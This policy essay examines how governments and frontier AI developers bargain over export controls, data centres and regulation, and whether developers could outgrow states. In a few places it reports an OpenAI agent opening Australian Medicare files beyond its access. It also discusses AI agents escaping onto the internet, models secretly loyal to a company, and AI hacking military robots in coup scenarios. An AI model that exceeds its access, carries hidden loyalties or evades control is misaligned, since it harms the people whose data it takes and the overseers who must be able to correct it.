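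Some of the competitors also offer subsidies. India has promised foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues think could be worth over half a billion dollars to a 100-megawatt site. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, plans more than six gigawatts of capacity and is seeking $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

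States have coordinated on corporate taxation, with mixed results. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals, so that companies would gain less by seeking out the lowest rate. In January 2026, after the United States threatened to retaliate, they exempted American-based multinationals from the main parts of the scheme.

### Carnegie's compute coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to lead a loose network of democracies that build AI infrastructure together. Members would approve each other's investments faster, secure minerals jointly, research AI safety together and adopt common rules on testing and reporting incidents. They might also sign an agreement not to undercut each other's taxes, and exporters could favour members when allocating chips. The proposal's main aim is to keep AI development in democracies, but common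 rules would also make it harder for a developer to win concessions by making host countries compete.

One proposal is for governments to offer developers speed instead of money, in exchange for commitments such as cleaner power, grid upgrades or taxes. This is good bargaining advice. If a government can bring a 100-megawatt site into service a year earlier at no cost to itself, the developer gains about $550 million, and an equal split would give the public concessions worth $275 million. Taxpayers would have to fund a subsidy of the same size.

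Most potential members can't yet offer that speed. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing power, and construction had not begun on its planned "Gigafactories" when the study appeared in June 2026. Many voters dislike data centres, so elected officials who speed up approvals could be voted out.

Distrust is another obstacle. American tariffs on allies make a common supply chain harder to build, and allied governments doubt that Washington is reliable. Some are making other arrangements, such as the joint data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion that France and the UAE are pursuing. The coalition would also have no formal structure, so it could not punish a member that broke the common rules to win a large project.

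The United States has the least reason to accept binding rules, because it already controls the chips. The UAE, negotiating alone with the United States, made large concessions to get them. Allies bargaining together might get better terms than the UAE did, which is a good reason for them to want a coalition and for the United States to prefer separate deals.

### What the European Union can demand

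The European Union hosts little computing power but has about 450 million people. Its AI Act applies to a developer that offers a general-purpose model there, no matter where it trained the model. The developer must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, it must also assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model weights.

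Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It starts by requesting documents and information, and it can fine a developer just for giving incorrect or misleading answers. It can also test a model itself, order changes, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

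The maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue is $138 million. A fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue and could reach about $1 billion even if only the first nine months were counted. The maximum rises with the company's revenue, unlike the fixed fines in Illinois.

Companies have responded to European rules by holding products back. Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard until July 2023, about four months after its first release, because the Irish data regulator wanted more information. Meta released its social network Threads in the EU five months later than in the US. Apple delayed its AI features for iPhones in the EU, and in 2024 Meta refused to license some of its Llama models to European companies.

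These delays hurt European users, but most of the products eventually launched there. A developer that left the market completely would lose its revenue there to competitors. The clearest example of the regulators' strength is Italy, a single member state. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

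A developer can also ask its home government for help. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. European officials who want to fine an American developer must therefore consider that the United States might respond with tariffs on European cars or limits on the export of Nvidia chips to European data centres.

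### Australia and the Medicare files

Australia has about 28 million people, so a developer would lose much less by leaving it than by leaving the EU. Australia's position became important in 2026, when an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of this after a delay, and a hearing followed in October.

A hearing can get a company to explain itself in public and make promises that officials can later hold it to. But an Australian committee can't impose a fine and has no practical way to compel a witness who stays in California. The privacy regulator would have to go to court to seek a penalty, and even the maximum would be small for OpenAI, though large for a local business. For a serious breach by a company, the maximum is the highest of A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained, or 30% of its Australian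 turnover over the relevant period.

Australia has more to offer as a possible host. In December 2025 OpenAI and the Australian company NextDC announced plans for an A$7 billion data centre in Sydney, and the government has promised faster decisions for AI data centres that serve the national interest. The government could make those faster decisions conditional on prompt warning of incidents. Such a promise would be a very small burden on OpenAI, and even a few days' notice could help officials protect patients' records.

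An earlier dispute between Australia and Facebook shows that a medium-sized country can get a foreign technology company to pay its publishers by making some concessions. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia to resist a law that would make it pay publishers. It restored the news about a week later, after the government softened the law to give the company some room to choose whom to pay, and then signed deals with several publishers.

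### Preparing for an American cut-off

The June 2026 export order, which briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, gave other governments a reason to reduce their dependence on American companies. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that the order will lead countries to develop their own AI. The article cites a finding that three American companies control 85% of cloud computing in Canada, so a Canadian model might still run on their servers.

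Several countries already have domestic models, including France, where Mistral is based, and Switzerland, where public universities released the open model Apertus in 2025. A domestic model can improve a government's bargaining position even if it is less capable than the best American model, provided it can keep tax offices and hospitals working during a dispute. But the Swiss universities trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, and a country that needs new chips every few years is still exposed to American export rules.

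Chinese open-weight models are quicker to adopt. A government can download one and run it on local machines, and nobody can take it back. Prospect cites Stanford University's finding that the gap between Chinese and American models has "effectively closed", though newer results suggest a gap remains. In September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general index, while Xiaomi reported 46 for its best open-weight model. A government using Chinese models depends on Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones, and has to check them for security flaws and political bias.

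### Comparing the four kinds of state

A government's leverage depends on whether the developer has its headquarters, its data centres, its customers or its suppliers there.

| State | What it can withhold | How quickly a developer feels it | What limits its demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Permission to export, public contracts | Hours or days | Courts, and harm to its own users |
| Host | Permits, power, stable taxes | At once for a new site, and for years after construction | Rival hosts, and its own need for chips |
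| Market | Customers | Days for a ban, years for a fine | Delayed products, and retaliation by the home state |
| Supplier | Chips, machines, minerals | Months or years | Lost sales, and harm to developers it has no quarrel with |

The home state has the most precise power, because it can give an order to one company and not to its competitors. A supplier such as the Netherlands has an irreplaceable product, but it sells to chip makers and can't easily single out a developer. It can still bargain effectively with another government, because a shortage would affect that government's whole country.

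The United States holds all four positions with its own developers, so if a developer moves one activity abroad, the United States still controls the others. The UAE is a host, an investor and a customer, but it depends on the United States for chips. The UAE can bargain hard with OpenAI over the terms of a lease. But if the United States tells OpenAI not to offer a model abroad, the UAE can do little to compensate OpenAI for disobeying.

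## Whether developers could do without states

A developer that leaves one government's territory ends up in another's. Some writers think AI itself could end developers' dependence on states, either because private firms gradually take over what governments do or because a single developer becomes too powerful for any government to command.

### Hammond's argument from falling costs

Samuel Hammond made the first argument in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where he is now chief economist. He starts from Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because hiring staff can cost less than finding contractors, agreeing terms with them and checking their work. Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. A factory and its neighbours could in principle negotiate over smoke, but with thousands of neighbours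 it is cheaper for a government to tax the smoke. If AI makes negotiating, monitoring and judging cheap, part of the case for having a government do these things disappears.

Easier monitoring can also make governments bigger. Hammond cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso of the spread of railways and telegraphs across the United States between 1817 and 1905. It found that the federal bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to watch distant officials. Hammond expects the opposite this time because companies adopt AI faster than agencies do, and because the Constitution restricts what the government may find out about people but mostly does not restrict private organisations. For example, a court could not make a defendant use a nearly perfect lie detector, but a private community might require a test from anyone who wanted to live there.

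His main example is ride-hailing. In a second Foundation for American Innovation essay, he writes that taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York City fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and that customer ratings partly replaced licences. But New York's taxi commission still licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of their cars and set minimum pay.

In the same essay, Hammond forecasts, with dates, what would happen if the American government changed little or not at all. He means the forecasts as a warning, because he would prefer a government that adopts AI itself and stays within legal limits. Some of them can now be compared with events.

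| Forecast | Hammond's date | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most online content is synthetic | 2024–2027 | Hard to check, because no tool reliably identifies AI-written text |
| AI agents escape onto the internet and infect computers | 2024–2027 | Partly right: an OpenAI agent opened Medicare files in Australia |
| Governments rush to nationalise compute | 2024–2027 | Mostly wrong so far: companies own the great majority of it |
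| Developers can't build data centres fast enough | 2028–2031 | Already true |
| The most powerful models must pass safety evaluations | 2028–2031 | Federal reviews are voluntary, and Illinois audits begin in 2028 |
| AI judges move much civil and commercial law into private arbitration | 2032–2035 | One institution offers an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, with human review |
| Consumers trust AI underwriters more than public inspectors | 2032–2035 | Small specialist insurers exist, but others are excluding AI from their policies |
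| Neighbourhoods run their own drones and surveillance networks | 2036–2039 | Too early to judge |

The shortage of data centres came sooner than Hammond expected, but that forecast is about how fast AI spreads. He doesn't expect private firms to displace courts and inspectors until the 2030s, so his record so far is weak evidence of whether they will.

In February 2026 the research organisation Forethought released a podcast interview with Hammond. According to Forethought's summary, he again discussed how falling transaction costs could lead to private alternatives to government. He also discussed "distributed denial of service" attacks on courts and regulators, using a computer security term for flooding a server with more requests than it can handle. The interview also covered AI that enforces existing laws more perfectly and Estonia's digital government as a model, both of which point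 towards a stronger state. His prediction therefore depends a good deal on whether public agencies or private firms learn to use AI first.

Even if Hammond is right about courts and inspectors, frontier developers may gain little bargaining power, because governments can't credibly threaten to withhold courts or ordinary policing from one company anyway. The measures that hurt developers most in 2026 were prohibitions, such as the export order against Anthropic and the halt to grid connections in Texas, and cheaper contracts don't lift prohibitions. Arbitration also still depends on someone who can seize a defaulter's assets, and insurers still need someone else to pay for a catastrophe.

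An overwhelmed agency might fail to enforce its prohibitions, and Hammond expects regulators to lose track of most of what they are supposed to police. They would probably lose track of small firms and individual users first. Frontier developers are few, their data centres are visible from space, and the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models with one letter. Hammond also expects that after 2040 private infrastructure providers, instead of governments, will give permission to deploy new AI systems. A developer without its own infrastructure would then still need permission, but from a company that could refuse without giving reasons a court would review.

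### An overbearing state and an absent one

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make the state too strong as well as too weak. The paper defines AGI as a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. It borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that people are free only while the state and the rest of society are about equally strong. A government could use AGI for surveillance and control on a scale no human bureaucracy could manage, and become what the paper calls a despotic Leviathan. Or companies and other private groups could use it to outperform the government, which would lose legitimacy and become an absent Leviathan.

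The same government could be overbearing in some functions and absent in others. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax authority whose new software correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the authority had no procedure for handling the results, so it acted late or inconsistently. An agency like that could collect far more information about people without getting any better at its job.

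The authors recommend privacy-protecting technology, human oversight of automated decisions, rules that officials can update quickly and new ways for citizens to take part. Developers have their own reasons to want a state that is strong enough to protect their models from foreign spies but limited enough not to take the models itself.

### The argument from capability

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra considers a more abrupt change on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software companies already need it to find flaws before attackers do, and police may one day need it to stop murders by drone. The leading developers are now within months of each other, so a government that distrusts one company's system can use another's. That could change if AI took over most AI research. If AI made research ten times faster, a company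 three months ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to thirty months of work at today's pace.

The leader's AI might then be too strong for any other company or public institution to defend against. Cotra describes two ways this could give a company power over a state. The government might run its police and armed forces on AI secretly loyal to the company, or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons. Her conclusion depends on how fast AI improves once it is doing the research.

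Cotra is interested in two safeguards. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outside inspectors would check both. The first rule can conflict with government reviews before release. If officials delay a launch while the developer's researchers keep using the model, they widen the gap in access that Cotra wants to close.

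Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or one person, could take over a state. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI that surpassed the best human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that could also control robots, would remove this check. The report identifies three dangers:

- Leaders could replace people with AI that obeys only them.
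- A developer's chief executive could build hidden loyalties into AI that the armed forces later adopt.
- A few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems.

Forethought wants developers to forbid their models to help with a coup, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, build security that even senior executives can't bypass, and give several independent bodies access to their best systems. It wants governments to require these steps, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and let no single person direct enough of it to seize power. It also wants them to avoid merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. If a state nationalised the leading developer to prevent a corporate coup, it could become easier for a president to stage one.

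The report assumes abilities far beyond those of AI in 2025, and acknowledges broad disagreement about when or whether they will arrive. The first two dangers it describes arise only if institutions such as armies adopt the systems, which gives governments some control over the risk. An executive who staged a successful coup would be running a state, and would still need its courts, taxes and army.

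### Bremmer's digital sovereignty

The political scientist Ian Bremmer thinks companies already have some of the power of states. In 2021 he called the world "technopolar", and in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* he explained that a handful of technology companies had gained enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security away from states. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* quotes him as saying that they exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, but also that they "face constraints on their power to act". Spending figures give his claim some support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts American private investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal money for non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025.

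Bremmer's best example is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. It kept Ukraine connected after Russia invaded in 2022, but Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend it to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and the Pentagon couldn't change his mind. However, the Pentagon later bought Starlink service for Ukraine under its own contract, and SpaceX needs American licences for every rocket it launches.

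By 2025 Bremmer had revised the claim, arguing in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that frontier technologies can't grow without state support, and that some technology leaders who once hoped to escape the state were now trying to capture it. He fears a fusion of the two, in which public institutions serve a small technology elite. Bradford similarly notes in *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order* (2026) that the companies some scholars call "new governors" have also become important assets for governments. Capture can give a company enormous influence, but a company that no longer needed the government would have little reason to spend money on capturing it.

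### Competing protectors and Nozick's dominant agency

The sociologist Max Weber defined the state in 1919 as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. By this definition, Bremmer's digital sovereigns aren't states. Platforms can delete users' accounts, but they are still subject to police who can arrest their chief executives. Private guards don't break the state's monopoly, because the state allows them their powers and can take those powers away.

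Hammond's gated communities and private cities might eventually have enough force to ignore the state. The philosopher Robert Nozick explained in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why that situation would probably not last. He imagined people without a government who pay competing agencies to protect them. Sooner or later, clients of two agencies quarrel, and the agencies disagree about who is right and fight. If one agency usually wins these fights, the loser's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own base, clients move or switch until each agency has a territory. If neither can win, they tire of fighting and agree to obey a common judge. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of enforcement.

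The dominant agency then stops outsiders from using methods it considers unreliable to punish its clients. Nozick argued that it would owe those outsiders compensation, and that the cheapest way to compensate them would be to protect them too. It would then control the use of force in its territory and protect everyone there, as a minimal state does.

The economist David Friedman argued in 1973 that agencies would agree on arbitrators in advance because fighting is expensive, so many agencies could survive. AI might strengthen his argument by making such agreements cheaper, or strengthen Nozick's by giving the agency with the best AI an advantage that no competitor could match. If defence becomes much cheaper than attack, small agencies have a better chance of surviving. Hammond is closer to Nozick. He writes in the Foundation for American Innovation series that, without dramatic technological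 change, anarchy would quickly turn back into centralised government because small jurisdictions would merge or be conquered.

A developer that escaped the existing state would therefore probably have to obey a new one or become one itself. Becoming one would be expensive, because the developer would have to police and defend a territory and persuade the people there to accept its rule, none of which helps to train a model.

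### Whether governments would allow it

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in March 2026 that no government would wait for a company to become that strong. He began with Dario Amodei's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson wrote that if a private company had built such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the armed forces, the United States would have every incentive to destroy it. John Gruber (2026) quotes his conclusion that the government will destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts "a subservient position". Thompson accepted that AI was not yet that powerful.

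A developer can promise to stay obedient, but if it later becomes stronger than the state, nobody can make it keep the promise. A government that expects this has a reason to act while it still can. In a hypothetical case, breaking up a developer would cost a government $500 billion in lost output, and losing control of the developer would cost it $20 trillion. If the breakup would definitely prevent the loss of control, the government should act as soon as it thinks the chance of losing control is above 2.5%. A developer can lower the government's estimate of that chance by admitting inspectors and sharing its best models with several agencies, which are also among the safeguards that Forethought recommends. Breaking up the developer would also cost much more if a foreign rival then took the lead.

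In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, agrees with Thompson. He argues that a state can no longer make laws if a private force can defeat it, so developers must submit to the state or try to overthrow it. Smith also quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, who thought the Pentagon had a point about the contract but should just have cancelled it. Ball thinks that threatening to ruin a company for refusing the government's terms undermines private property.

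Others objected to Thompson's reliance on force. Nilay Patel, a technology journalist, called Thompson's essay a case for fascism. Gruber replied that elected leaders, not the heads of defence contractors, should decide defence policy, but he complained that Congress was absent from the dispute. Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?* criticises Thompson's closing remark that "the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it". Thompson's defenders can say that he was describing how governments behave, not approving of it.

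His two outcomes did not cover what happened in 2026. By the end of November, Anthropic had kept its limits and its chief executive, and a court had struck down the harshest measures against it. His prediction may still hold for a company that could rival an army, but the case suggests that a government with other suppliers will tolerate a good deal of defiance.

Such a company would also be physically exposed for a long time before it could defend itself. Iranian drones disabled data centres in the Gulf that Amazon had no lawful or practical way to defend. At home, police can arrest executives, and *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points out that a government can cut AI companies off from public electricity grids and restrict their supply of chips. A company that built weapons to protect its sites would need factories, test ranges and staff who kept the work secret.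 Forethought describes how a company could avoid this by having its AI hack into military robots that the state already owns. Physical exposure is a strong reason to doubt that a company could resist a state today, but it would be a weaker one if armies came to rely on machines that can be turned against them.

### The English East India Company

The nearest historical example of a company with the powers of a state is the English East India Company, which Singh and Reuel also mention. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Later monarchs let it build forts, raise troops, make war and run courts. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. By the early nineteenth century its army had about 200,000 men.

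The British government first gained real control when the company ran short of money. Military spending, a famine in Bengal and a European credit crisis left it unable to pay its debts in 1772, and it asked for help. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and limited its dividends until it repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of the same year created a governor-general and council for Bengal, named the first holders of those posts and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about Indian government and revenue.

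The company could still resist in London. In 1783 it helped to defeat a bill that would have handed control to commissioners chosen by Parliament. Pitt's India Act of 1784 was milder. It let a government board direct the company's political and military affairs but left the directors their trade and most appointments. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and nearly all its remaining commerce in 1833. In 1858, after the Indian uprising of the previous year, Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown, 85 years after the first act.

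The Crown took over a working administration from the East India Company. It kept the tax system, the civil service and the treaties, and charged the company's debts to Indian taxpayers. The company's directors chose seven of the first fifteen members of the council that advised the new minister for India, and its shareholders continued to receive a guaranteed dividend until 1874. The army was harder to transfer because many European soldiers objected to being moved without their consent, and about 10,000 took their discharge.

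The East India Company had an army in India but still depended on the British state, because its directors, shareholders and most valuable customers were in Britain. It needed the Royal Navy, and it needed Parliament to renew its charter, normally every twenty years, when ministers could demand new terms. The Dutch East India Company ended in a similar way in the 1790s, when the Dutch state took over its possessions and debts.

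AI developers are weaker than the East India Company in most of these respects. They have no territory, taxes or soldiers, and most of their leaders live under the jurisdiction of American courts. Messages from London took months to reach Calcutta, while Lutnick's letter took effect the same day. But an American company doesn't need Congress to renew its charter, as the East India Company needed Parliament to, so the government has no regular chance to renegotiate the terms. A developer's staff could also leave after a takeover far more easily than a province could.

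A financial rescue might provide such an occasion. Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, and a sudden fall in sales could force a developer with such commitments to ask for public help. The most important difference may be how much time a government has to act. Parliament took 85 years to establish full control, and people in Bengal suffered badly under the company's rule in the meantime. If AI research accelerates as Cotra fears, a government might have only months.

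### Signs that dependence is falling

High revenue doesn't show that a developer is independent, and neither do gas turbines that need a state permit. More reliable signs would include these:

- **Defying an order.** A developer keeps selling a model after its home government forbids it, and suffers no serious loss. In June 2026 Anthropic obeyed within hours.
- **Borrowing without courts.** Banks lend a developer billions of dollars under contracts that no public court will enforce, and charge no more interest than usual.
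- **Replacing chips without permission.** A developer runs a large data centre through several generations of chips without an export licence or a supplier that any government could stop.
- **Defending a site.** A company protects a data centre from a military attack with weapons that the host state did not authorise and could not remove.

Two other measures would show that states were becoming more dependent on developers, which would also shift bargaining power. One is how long an agency needs to replace a supplier. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and a longer period for phasing out the next model would suggest that the government's position had weakened. The other is the gap between a developer's best internal model and the best model anyone else can use. Officials can't measure this from public releases, so they would need inspectors inside the companies before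 the gap became large.
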